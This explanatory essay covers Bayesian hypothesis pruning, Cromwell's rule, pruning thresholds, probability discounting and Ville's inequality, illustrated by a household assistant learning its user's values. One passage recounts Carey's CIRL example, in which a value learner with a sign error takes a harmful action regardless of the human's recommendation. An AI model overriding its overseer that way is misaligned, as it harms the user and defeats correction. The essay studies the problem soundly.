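# When pruning unlikely hypotheses makes a learning agent discard the true one

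## Bayes' rule, Cromwell's rule, and the difference between a small weight and none

A Bayesian learning agent gives each of its hypotheses a weight and adjusts the weights as observations arrive. The hypotheses may concern the world, what a particular person values, or both. Long lists of hypotheses take up memory and computing time, so agents often prune them by removing hypotheses whose weight has become very small, though the data have not ruled them out. Most pruned hypotheses are false, but occasionally an agent prunes the true one. The consequences then depend mostly on whether the true hypothesis still has a tiny weight somewhere or has none. This question comes up in ordinary statistics. It also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, where the missing hypothesis may be the correct account of someone's values.

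A hypothesis in this sense must assign a probability to every observation the agent might make. "The user likes a tidy house" does not qualify until it also specifies how often such a user leaves a cup on the table. The probability that a hypothesis assigns to what the agent observed is its likelihood. Its prior weight is the probability the agent gives it before the observation, and its posterior weight is the probability afterwards. These labels are relative to a particular observation. "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior," as the statistician Dennis Lindley (2000) remarks in *The Philosophy of Statistics*.

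Bayes' rule connects the two. The posterior weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight times its likelihood. For comparing two hypotheses A and B the odds form is handier, and the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* states it like this:

posterior odds of A to B = (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B) × prior odds of A to B

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. If A starts at odds of 1 to 2 and the observation is six times as likely under A as under the alternative, the odds become 6 to 2, or 3 to 1.

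### A household assistant with four candidates

Consider a household assistant that cleans, shops and decides what to throw away. It does not know what its user cares about, so it considers four possible sets of values. Under Order, the user wants clear surfaces and little clutter. Under Thrift, the user wants nothing useful to go to waste. Under Quiet, the user mostly wants the assistant to stay out of the way. Under Keepsakes, the user wants to keep objects with a history, including broken ones. Keepsakes is the true set, but based on what the assistant has seen so far, it gives the four sets weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, respectively.

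Researchers study such problems as assistance games. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the standard form, in which the human knows the goal, the robot does not, and the robot updates its posterior over candidate goals after each human action. In their example, the human and robot stack blocks, and the goal is one of two Tetris shapes. To compute the likelihoods, the robot needs a model of how people act on their goals. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person picks an action grows exponentially with the action's value. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot uses this model to form an initial posterior from a person's demonstrations, then refines it by asking the person to compare options.

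Keepsakes is true if the user's behaviour arises with the probabilities Keepsakes gives. An assistance game has a true hypothesis of this kind by construction. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains that the game contains a true reward function that the AI does not know, and that whoever sets up the game must also commit to some connection between rewards and behaviour.

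*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin for the objection that people's values may be incommensurable, with no common scale on which to weigh one against another. If so, the utility function that the assistant is trying to estimate does not exist, and spreading weight over many candidate functions cannot express that possibility. Lindley objected for a different reason. He held that a model describes a relationship between a person and the world, so it is "unsound to refer to the true model", except perhaps where most people agree on one. Neither objection invalidates the arithmetic of weights, but Berlin's suggests that for some users no candidate on any such list is true, so pruning has no true hypothesis to remove. That problem is misspecified and needs separate treatment.

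### Cromwell's rule

Lindley's first rule of probability is that a probability lies between 0 and 1. A stricter version, which he calls Cromwell's rule, allows a probability of 1 only for a statement that follows logically from what the person knows or assumes. Since the probabilities of a statement and its denial sum to 1, the rule also allows 0 only for what is logically false. The name comes from a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote in 1650, from a camp outside Edinburgh, to talk the Church of Scotland out of supporting Charles II. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge programme on risk, he asked the churchmen to consider that they might be wrong to believe the Word of God was behind their actions.

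Lindley's best-known illustration is in the textbook *Making Decisions*, and Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reprints the passage. Someone who assigns zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese "will never be influenced by any data", even if an army of astronauts returns with samples of the cheese. Lindley advised giving the hypothesis a small probability, such as one in a million.

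This is because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a large enough ratio can make a small weight large, but a weight of zero stays zero whatever the ratio. Mathematicians call zero an absorbing value because a process that reaches it never leaves.

Suppose the assistant keeps throwing out useless old objects, such as a cracked mug or a faded postcard, and the user keeps taking them back out of the bin. Each rescue has a probability of 0.8 under Keepsakes and 0.2 under the other three hypotheses, so it multiplies the odds in favor of Keepsakes by four. Ten rescues multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, raising them from 1:999 to about 1,050:1.

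| Rescues seen | Weight, starting at 0.001 | Weight, starting at one in a million | Weight, starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.000016 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.506 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 0.062 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.512 | 0 |

The multiplication is valid only if, under each hypothesis, one rescue does not make the next more likely. Ten rescues in one afternoon should count for less than ten spread over a year, because a single sentimental mood could have led to all ten.

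Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) write in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* that recovery from a very low prior takes "a tremendous amount of new evidence". The amount depends on the likelihood ratio. With observations as informative as these rescues, a starting weight a thousand times smaller requires about five more of them. With a ratio of only 1.1, Keepsakes would need 73 observations to rise from 0.001 to even odds. The same paper describes two experiments in which people's judgements seemed to break Cromwell's rule, and models them with the probability theory of quantum mechanics, which lets a probability of zero rise. That may be right about people, but it doesn't help an agent that updates by Bayes' rule.

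*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a bound on how much an agent can lose relative to a hypothesis that starts at weight w. The agent gives any run of observations at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The agent is one bit behind when it has given the actual events half as much probability as the hypothesis did, so it never falls more than log₂(1/w) bits behind, however long the run. For a weight of 0.001, this limit is about 10 bits. For a weight of zero there is no limit, and an assistant without Keepsakes falls 2 bits further behind each time the user rescues a postcard, reaching 20 bits after ten rescues.

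Philosophers debate nearly the same requirement under the name Regularity, which forbids a credence (degree of belief) of zero in any logically consistent proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reports a betting argument for it that Kemeny and Shimony published in 1955. In the assistant's case, suppose a ticket pays $100 if Keepsakes is true. An assistant with zero credence in Keepsakes considers the ticket worthless and will give it away, though it cannot gain by doing so and may lose $100. Critics question how bad this is, since the loss is only possible, while the usual betting arguments in this field show that an agent is certain to lose money.

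The harder case for Regularity is a continuum of hypotheses. Someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives zero to a bias of exactly 0.5, which seems reasonable. Robots often face this case because their hypotheses are often vectors of real-valued reward weights, as in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Such a robot needs to protect the weight of a region of hypotheses. The person with the coin gives 0.02 to biases between 0.49 and 0.51, and enough tosses can bring that close to 1. The problem does not arise for a finite list like the assistant's.

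### Three routes to zero

The simplest way for Keepsakes to have no weight is for the designer to leave it off the list of hypotheses. The designer thought of tidiness, thrift and quiet, but not of sentiment. The assistant then behaves exactly as if someone had decided that Keepsakes was impossible, though no one did.

A hypothesis can also give an observation a likelihood of zero. If Order includes the claim that an orderly user never leaves a cup out overnight, one cup left out permanently eliminates Order, even at a prior weight of 0.6. Sometimes learning should eliminate a hypothesis. Updating on evidence that contradicts a hypothesis takes its weight to zero, which some philosophers hold against Regularity. Regularity's defenders reply with a softer rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, which need not take any weight to zero. In the cup example, though, the zero likelihood is unjustified,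 because orderly people do leave cups out. A likelihood is itself a probability, so Cromwell's rule applies to it too. Models that treat people as perfectly rational easily produce unjustified zeros like this one, and a single slip can then eliminate the goal the person actually has.

The third way a hypothesis can reach zero weight is deletion below a threshold. Suppose the assistant has Keepsakes on its list with a weight of 0.001, and no observation has contradicted it. If the assistant's program deletes every hypothesis with a weight below, say, 0.01 (cut-offs in real use vary a good deal), the weight of Keepsakes becomes zero. Only this route discards a hypothesis that the agent already had and had no conclusive evidence against.

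Instead of deleting Keepsakes, an agent can set it aside and still avoid much of the computation. It leaves Keepsakes out of the working set, the hypotheses it consults when it decides, but still multiplies the weight of Keepsakes by the likelihood of each new observation. On the day of the pruning, an assistant that does this behaves just like one that deletes Keepsakes, since both consult Order, Thrift and Quiet and throw out the same postcard. With the cut-off at 0.01, two rescues raise the weight of Keepsakes to 0.016 and put it back in the working set, and after five it outweighs its three rivals combined. The assistant that deleted Keepsakes is still choosing among Order, Thrift and Quiet after ten rescues. However, an agent that sets hypotheses aside must keep computing a likelihood for each of them, and on a long list that may be most of the computation it hoped to avoid.

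### Whether the truth is on the list

Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the agent's prior gives the true hypothesis positive weight. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". A model is misspecified when no hypothesis on the agent's list, or no likelihood attached to one, matches how the data arise. Most theorems that guarantee good results for Bayesian learning assume that the problem is realizable.

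That assumption does not always hold. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent which is part of the world, and smaller than it, cannot hold an exact model of it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add that realizability fails when the environment contains other agents about as powerful as the learner, or more powerful. A household with a person in it seems to fit that description. An agent also can't always tell from its data whether the assumption holds. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) gives a proof involving a learner whose only hypothesis predicts one half for every question. In one world, each answer is a fresh coin flip, and the hypothesis is right. In another, every question has a fixed answer of 0 or 1, drawn at random beforehand, and the hypothesis is badly wrong. If there are so many questions that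 the learner hardly ever meets the same one twice, the data from the two worlds look alike, and no test can tell them apart much better than guessing.

A list of hypotheses can include every possible value of an unknown parameter and still be misspecified. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a value learner that considers both possible values of a parameter θ, 0 and 1, but has a sign error in the formula that turns θ into reward. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, but the system calculates its worth as 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the action is worth −50 to the human and the system values it at 54. The alternative is worth 1, so the system takes the harmful action whatever weights it gives the two hypotheses and whatever the human recommends. Keeping every hypothesis would not help this agent, because its posterior does not converge on the truth however long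 it learns.

Deleting a hypothesis can turn a realizable problem into a misspecified one. The assistant began with the true hypothesis, Keepsakes, on its list, so the theorems that assume realizability applied to it until it deleted Keepsakes.

### Why the agent does not notice

The remaining weights don't show the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ordinary Bayesian updating on conclusive evidence as dropping the possibilities that the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Deletion does the same two things without any evidence. If the assistant used a coarse cut-off of 0.1, it would remove both Quiet and Keepsakes, and Order would rise from 0.6 to 0.667 and Thrift from 0.3 to 0.333. The weights still sum to 1, and the assistant now looks more confident in Order, although the user has done nothing in the meantime.

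Discarding the true hypothesis also removes the motive to look for it. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the example of someone who is certain that Jupiter has no moons. This person may see no need to look through the telescope, and will probably dismiss any bright spots seen there as an optical illusion. The assistant is in a similar position. Order, Thrift and Quiet all give a rescued postcard the same probability, 0.2, so ten rescues leave their weights unchanged, and an assistant that asks questions only to tell its hypotheses apart has no reason to ask about postcards.

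## Why agents prune, and the rules they use

Agents most often prune to save computation, at the risk of deleting the true hypothesis and never finding out. After every observation, a Bayesian agent must compute a likelihood for each hypothesis on its list, and before a decision it may also have to work out the best plan under each one. These lists get long quickly. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) illustrates its method with a travel agency employee who passes on the restaurant tastes of three clients. Each client has four tastes and each taste has one of three strengths, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses about how the employee behaves.

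Evidence alone may not shorten an agent's list of hypotheses. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) start with hypotheses that each predict exactly one outcome, so a single wrong prediction removes a hypothesis for good. Hypotheses about people usually give probabilities instead, and such a hypothesis can fit badly for years without any observation ruling it out. For probabilistic hypotheses, Sunehag and Hutter add a threshold and remove those that fall below it.

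### Vetoes from unlikely hypotheses

Cautious agents have another reason to prune. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor to avoid traps, which are mistakes it can never recover from. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the advisor, and the agent assumes that the advisor never falls into a trap. If the advisor would never take some action under even one hypothesis, however small its weight, that action might be a trap, so the agent hands over the decision.

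Suppose the household assistant followed this rule and was about to throw out an empty milk carton. Among half a million candidate sets of values, there is probably one under which the user collects milk cartons and another under which leaving a carton on the counter is seriously wrong, so the assistant would have to ask about everything. Kosoy's agent avoids this by setting a hypothesis's weight to zero once that weight falls below a threshold, which lets the agent take "calculated risks".

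In the imitation learner that Cohen and colleagues propose, a hypothesis can veto an action partly or completely. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in its working set assigns to the user choosing it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose that under one hypothesis the user bins an old magazine with probability 0.9 and keeps it with probability 0.1, and under another the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest values are 0.2 for binning and 0.1 for keeping, so the learner acts alone 30% of the time and asks 70% of the time. If the working set also includes a hypothesis under which the user always gives magazines to a neighbour, all the lowest values are zero and the learner asks every time.

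An agent with nobody to ask can be cautious by choosing the plan with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite a 2003 finding by Gaskett that an extreme form of worst-case planning did more harm than good. Their own agent considers the worst case only among its more probable hypotheses.

### Tiny weights and huge stakes

Vetoes don't arise for an agent that averages over its hypotheses, because a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million contributes only a millionth of its value to the average. But a millionth of an enormous value can still be enormous. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) discusses the standard example, Pascal's Mugging. Nick Bostrom published a version of it in 2009, based on earlier informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion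 happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for ten livres. If Pascal gives the story a probability of one in ten quadrillion, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so he should pay. If he gives it a lower probability, the stranger can promise enough extra days to make up the difference.

Infinite values make this worse. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that someone who accepts such trades would in practice have to spend all their time chasing slight differences in the probability of infinite value.

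The argument assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily valuable. Kosoy restricts rewards to between 0 and 1 and scales their total to the same range, as do Cohen and Hutter, so a hypothesis with weight w can contribute at most w to the expected value of any plan. Limits on value have odd consequences in ethics. Kosonen points out that they make saving some very large number of lives for certain better than saving any larger number with a probability just below one. That seems tolerable in an assistant that cleans and shops. For agents with bounded rewards, computation and vetoes are stronger reasons to prune than the mugger is.

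### What it costs to drop a hypothesis

Let H be a hypothesis with weight w. Call the action that the agent would choose with H on its list b, and the action it chooses without H a. Dropping H then costs the agent, in expectation:

w × (value of b − value of a, if H is true) − (1 − w) × (value of a − value of b, if H is false)

The second term is never negative, because a is the best action when H is left out. The loss from pruning H is therefore at most the weight of H times what is at stake if H is true.

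In the household example, Keepsakes had a weight of 0.001. Suppose that throwing out an old object is worth 1 under the other three hypotheses, and keeping it is worth 0 under all four. Under Keepsakes, throwing out a cracked mug is worth −50, and throwing out a grandfather's broken watch is worth −5,000. With all four hypotheses, throwing out the mug has an expected value of 0.999 − 0.05 = 0.949, so the assistant throws it out. Throwing out the watch has an expected value of 0.999 − 5 = −4.001, so the assistant keeps it. Without Keepsakes, it throws out both. By the original weights, dropping the hypothesis loses no expected value on the mug and 4.001 on the watch, although its weight is the same in both cases.

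A rule based only on weight can't distinguish these cases. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes the same complaint about decision theories that exclude improbable states of the world. Once an agent excludes a state, it ignores both how small the risk is and how bad the outcome would be.

The expected loss from pruning also depends on how long the hypothesis is excluded. Suppose Keepsakes is true and the assistant, having deleted it, throws out one mug a week for ten years. It loses 520 mugs at 50 each, or 26,000 in total. With a weight of 0.001 on Keepsakes, the expected loss from deleting it is therefore up to 26. If the assistant instead set Keepsakes aside and restored it after ten mistakes, it would lose 500, and the expected loss would be at most 0.5.

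Pruning is especially risky for Kosoy's agent because the hypotheses it discards can be ones that predict traps, where mistakes do the most harm. The threshold partly accounts for this by shrinking as the agent plans further ahead. In Kosoy's analysis, it is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon ten thousand times longer calls for a threshold ten times lower. But the same threshold applies to every hypothesis, whether it predicts a trap or a minor nuisance.

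An agent could instead prune by weight times stakes. Unless the designer also limits the stakes, this exposes the agent to Pascal's mugging again, since a hypothesis with large enough stakes stays on the list however small its weight.

### The debate over ignoring small probabilities

Philosophers have argued about a similar policy for about three centuries. Kosonen calls it probability discounting and traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed that people should neglect cases of very small probability. Bernoulli was responding to his own St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss, so the expected prize is infinite. Buffon later suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, because he thought reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768.

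Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) is the best-known recent defence. His threshold, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, would barely exclude the mugger in the example above. His main argument is that people live only once. The usual case for maximizing expected value is that gains and losses average out over many repetitions. But nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble until they win, so someone who takes such gambles will almost certainly end up poor.

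Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts that this argument has some force for a person thinking about their own life, but argues that it has less in ethics. How the world goes depends on the decisions of many agents, and across all of those decisions the average outcome does come close to the expected one. A mass-produced household assistant looks more like Wilkinson's case than Monton's. If a million assistants each delete Keepsakes at a weight of 0.001, and the weights are accurate, about a thousand of them have deleted the hypothesis that matches their own user's values.

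The philosopher Nicholas Smith gives a different defence, closer to the computational reason for pruning. He argues that agents with limited time cannot compute probabilities to arbitrary precision, so any sensible rule must allow a margin of error ε. The accepted rule that an agent may ignore outcomes with probability zero then lets it ignore outcomes with probability below ε. Wilkinson answers that this new rule also needs a margin of error, which raises the threshold to 2ε, then 3ε, until the agent may ignore every outcome. His objection succeeds against the claim that every rule must allow a margin of error, but pruning to save memory does not depend on that claim. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to give a very improbable outcome any definite probability, and that rounding down to zero is then sometimes reasonable.

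Wilkinson, by contrast, defends fanaticism, the view that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, there is a prize large enough to make the gamble better. The simplest argument starts with saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better, saving vastly more with probability 0.999999² seems better still, and so on. After about 9.2 million such steps, the probability is below Buffon's threshold. If each gamble is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first. A discounter who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of winning it. Wilkinson admits that some people will accept this, and offers further arguments for them.

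Other work suggests that every position here has implications that are hard to accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that we must choose between timidity (at some point refusing to trade a little probability for any increase in the prize), recklessness (roughly, fanaticism) and giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism in all cases conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is just that any outcome could be better or worse. Intuition doesn't settle the matter either. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

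Some objections to discounting also apply to pruning. Kosonen notes that if outcomes are described in enough detail, every one falls below the threshold. Hypotheses can be split in the same way. If a designer replaces Order, at weight 0.6, with a hundred variants that differ only in how the user likes the towels folded, each starts at 0.006, and a cut-off of 0.01 removes them all.

Kosonen (2024) raises another objection in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, which is that discounters can lose money for nothing. Kosonen's earlier thesis gives an example. Ticket A pays a large prize for guessing all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. The chance of guessing seven is below the agent's threshold and the chance of guessing five is above it, so the agent considers A worthless and B worth having. It holds B, and knows that if it gets five numbers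 right, someone will offer to swap B for A. The agent will accept, because A will then need only two more numbers. Today, however, the swap looks like giving B away, so the agent pays a fee to prevent it, even though it could have kept B for free. Kosonen aims the example at a related view, on which people may disregard what they know will not happen, but a probability threshold leads to the same loss.

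An agent that sets hypotheses aside can fall for this because it later brings them back. An agent that has deleted "all seven numbers are right" avoids the fee because it always treats A as worthless, but it will also refuse the swap when five numbers are right and A has become the better ticket.

Monton's proposal concerns only decisions. Someone who ignores the mugger today can keep a tiny credence in the story and raise it if evidence of the Seventh Dimension appears. So even if Monton is right, his proposal supports setting hypotheses aside, but not deleting them.

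### Five pruning rules

Each rule below determines which hypotheses stay on the list or in the working set. In these rules, w is a hypothesis's posterior weight and p is its prior weight.

| Rule | A hypothesis stays if |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | w ≥ η |
| Ratio to the best | w ÷ (largest posterior weight) ≥ z |
| Share of the weight | it is in the smallest set of top-ranked hypotheses whose weights sum to more than β |
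| Cumulative ratio | w ≥ α × (total weight of all hypotheses ranked at or above it) |
| Posterior to prior | w ÷ p ≥ r |

Kosoy's agent uses the fixed threshold. With N hypotheses, the heaviest has a weight of at least 1/N, so at least one hypothesis survives if η is below 1/N.

Statisticians call the ratio-to-the-best rule Occam's window. David Madigan and Adrian Raftery proposed it in 1994 for averaging over a manageable number of statistical models. They drop a model if the best one has more than C times its posterior weight. A common choice is C = 20, which is the same as z = 0.05. The full version also drops a model when a simpler model nested inside it has more weight. Sunehag and Hutter compare likelihoods instead of posterior weights, which leaves out the prior.

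The share rule comes from Cohen and Hutter, who call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". Cohen and colleagues use the cumulative ratio. They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the truth, which the designer has to estimate. In the restaurant example, they set α to 10⁻¹⁴.

The last rule measures how well a hypothesis has predicted the observations since the start. By Bayes' rule, w ÷ p equals the hypothesis's likelihood divided by the prior-weighted average likelihood of the list. A ratio of 4 means the hypothesis gave the observations four times as much probability as the list did on average.

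### The rules applied to one household

Suppose an assistant in another household adds a fifth candidate, Display, under which the user wants possessions out where guests can see them. The designer thought Keepsakes very unlikely and gave the other four roughly equal weights. After some weeks the weights have changed as follows.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Posterior ÷ best | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Posterior ÷ prior |
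|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Thrift | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| Quiet | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.072 | 0.28 |
| Keepsakes | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 4 |
| Display | 0.245 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.041 |

A fixed threshold of 0.05, a 0.05 ratio to the best hypothesis, a share of 0.95 and a cumulative ratio of 0.05 all keep Order, Thrift and Quiet. All four rules drop Keepsakes, although its weight has quadrupled and it has predicted the user's behaviour better than any other hypothesis on the list. A posterior-to-prior threshold of 0.05 and Sunehag and Hutter's likelihood ratio, also at 0.05, both keep Keepsakes and drop only Display, whose weight has fallen to about a twenty-fifth of its prior weight.

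Looser settings would let the first four rules keep Keepsakes too. A fixed threshold of 0.015, for example, keeps it and drops Display. But these rules all rank hypotheses by posterior weight and cut the ranking at some point, so no setting lets them keep Keepsakes and drop Quiet, which ranks higher. A posterior-to-prior threshold of 0.5 keeps Keepsakes and drops Quiet, because Keepsakes has gained weight and Quiet has lost most of its own.

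The first four rules agree here because one hypothesis is well ahead and the list is short. On a list of a thousand hypotheses with equal weights of 0.001, the fixed threshold of 0.05 keeps none, the ratio to the best keeps all of them, the share rule keeps 951, and the cumulative ratio keeps an arbitrary 20. The cumulative ratio never keeps more than 1/α hypotheses, because the nth in the ranking has at most 1/n of the running total, so this rule is useful for limiting computation.

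Small weights can also add up. If one hypothesis has a weight of 0.1 and 900 others have 0.001 each, the fixed threshold, the ratio to the best and the cumulative ratio all keep only the first and discard 90% of the total weight. Only the share rule limits the total weight the agent drops, to less than 1 − β, but in this example the agent has to keep 852 hypotheses.

None of the five rules depends on the stakes. All of them would still drop Display in the second household even if ignoring it could cause the user a loss of 10,000. At a weight of 0.01, that is an expected loss of up to 100.

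The posterior-to-prior rule protects Keepsakes because it doesn't depend on how small a hypothesis's weight is. For the same reason, it does little to solve the problems that led agents to prune. Before any data arrive, every ratio is 1 and the whole list survives. A hypothesis under which the user collects milk cartons might start with a weight of one in a billion and stay there because nothing the assistant sees bears on it. Its ratio would remain 1, so the rule would keep it, and under Kosoy's safety test it would still prevent the assistant from throwing out milk cartons.

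## How likely the truth is to be dropped when the assumptions hold

Unlucky observations can cause a true hypothesis to be dropped. If Keepsakes is true, the user wants to keep old objects and rescues each one from the bin with probability 0.8, but still leaves it there with probability 0.2. Each object left in the bin divides the odds of Keepsakes by four. Three in a row divide the odds by 64, and any of the five rules might then drop the hypothesis.

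The chance of dropping the true hypothesis has a simple limit. Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list with prior weight p, and the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Then for any fraction δ, the chance that the hypothesis's posterior weight ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. For example, a true hypothesis that starts at 0.001 has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 0.00001. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a paper about blocking an AI system's actions when they are too likely to cause harm.

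### The inverse of the weight

The proof follows the inverse of the true hypothesis's weight, 1 ÷ w, which becomes large when the weight becomes small. Suppose Keepsakes currently has a weight of 0.2, so its odds are 1:4 and the inverse is 5. If the user rescues the next object, the odds become 4:4, the weight 0.5 and the inverse 2. If the user leaves the object in the bin, the odds become 1:16, the weight 1/17 and the inverse 17. Since Keepsakes is true, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected inverse is

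0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 17 = 5

which is where it started. The same thing happens with any list and any observation. Let P(x) be the probability that the true hypothesis gives to an observation x, and let M(x) be the average probability that the whole list gives it, using the current weights. Bayes' rule changes the weight from w to w × P(x) ÷ M(x), so the new inverse is M(x) ÷ (w × P(x)). To find the expected inverse, multiply this by the probability that x occurs and add up over all possible observations. Because the hypothesis is true, that probability is P(x), which cancels and leaves M(x) ÷ w. The values of M(x) sum to 1, so the total is 1 ÷ w.

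The total can also be smaller, because a rival may give some probability to an observation that the true hypothesis rules out. That observation never occurs, so its part of the sum is missing. The inverse weight of the truth therefore stays level or falls in expectation. Mathematicians call a quantity that stays level in expectation a martingale, and one that does not rise in expectation a supermartingale.

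*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same argument for the odds against the true hypothesis, which equal the inverse weight minus 1. In the example, these odds start at 4 and move to either 1 or 16, with an expected value of 4.

The true hypothesis's weight tends to rise. In the example, its expected value goes from 0.2 to about 0.41. But a rising average doesn't rule out frequent deep falls, because a fall from 0.2 to almost zero lowers the average by only 0.2. The same fall makes the inverse of the weight very large, so such falls can't happen often without raising the average inverse.

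### A fair bet against the truth

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, use gambling to explain results of this kind. For example, a gambler with $1 might bet against Keepsakes at prices that are fair if Keepsakes is true. A ticket that pays $1 if the user rescues the next object costs 80 cents, and one that pays $1 if the user leaves it in the bin costs 20 cents.

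The gambler divides the money between the two tickets according to the assistant's current predictions. With Keepsakes at 0.2 and the other hypotheses at 0.8 in total, the assistant gives a rescue a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. So the gambler spends 32 cents on rescue tickets and 68 cents on bin tickets, and ends up with 40 cents if the object is rescued or $3.40 if it is left in the bin. The inverse weight changed by the same factors, 0.4 (from 5 to 2) or 3.4 (from 5 to 17).

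If the gambler keeps reinvesting everything, their money always equals p ÷ w, the prior weight of Keepsakes divided by its current weight. The weight can fall to a hundredth of its prior value only if the gambler turns $1 into $100 on fair bets. The chance of that is at most 1 in 100, since otherwise the gambler could expect to make a profit. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result, now known as Ville's inequality, in 1939 and called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin.

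### Why one bound covers all time

Markov's inequality is enough for a single date fixed in advance. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 on that date. But an agent that prunes after every observation has a new chance to drop the truth each time, and a 1% risk on each of several hundred days could add up to near certainty. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) describes Ville's inequality as a strengthening of Markov's that includes "a search over time steps", so the 1% bound covers all the days together.

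*SCARCE* (2026) has a short proof, which works by stopping at the first crossing. In the gambler's case, it goes like this:

- The gambler plays for at most 1,000 rounds and quits on reaching $100.
- Every bet is fair, so quitting early cannot raise the gambler's expected final wealth above $1.
- Let q be the chance that the gambler reaches $100 within the 1,000 rounds. Those cases alone contribute at least 100 × q dollars to the expected wealth, and the other cases contribute nothing negative.
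- So 100 × q is at most 1, and q is at most 0.01.

Nothing in the argument depends on the number 1,000. The same limit holds for a billion rounds, and therefore for play without end.

A pruning rule acts whenever a hypothesis's weight falls too low, so the data determine when it acts. Researchers create the same problem when they collect data until a result looks significant. As Ramdas and colleagues recount, the statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, and in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. Ville's inequality holds however often the agent checks the weights.

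### How tight the bound is

In the household, each object has a 0.8 probability of dividing the odds against Keepsakes by four and a 0.2 probability of multiplying them by four. The chance that these odds ever grow to 4ᵏ times their starting value is exactly 1 in 4ᵏ. For a 64-fold rise, the chance is 1 in 64, which equals the upper bound from Ville's inequality. For a 100-fold rise, the bound is 1%, but the odds jump from 64 to 256 times their starting value, so the chance is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Ramdas and colleagues call this effect overshoot and say it is usually minor in practice.

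Bengio and colleagues show that no better bound holds in general. Their example has two hypotheses about a series of ones and zeros. The true hypothesis assigns probability δ to a one at the first step, and its rival assigns probability 1. After that, both assign equal probability to a one and a zero at every step. With probability δ, the first observation is a one, and the true hypothesis's weight falls from p to δp ÷ (δp + 1 − p). If δ and p are both 0.01, the new weight is about 0.000101, barely above δp. It then stays there, because every later observation is equally likely under both hypotheses.

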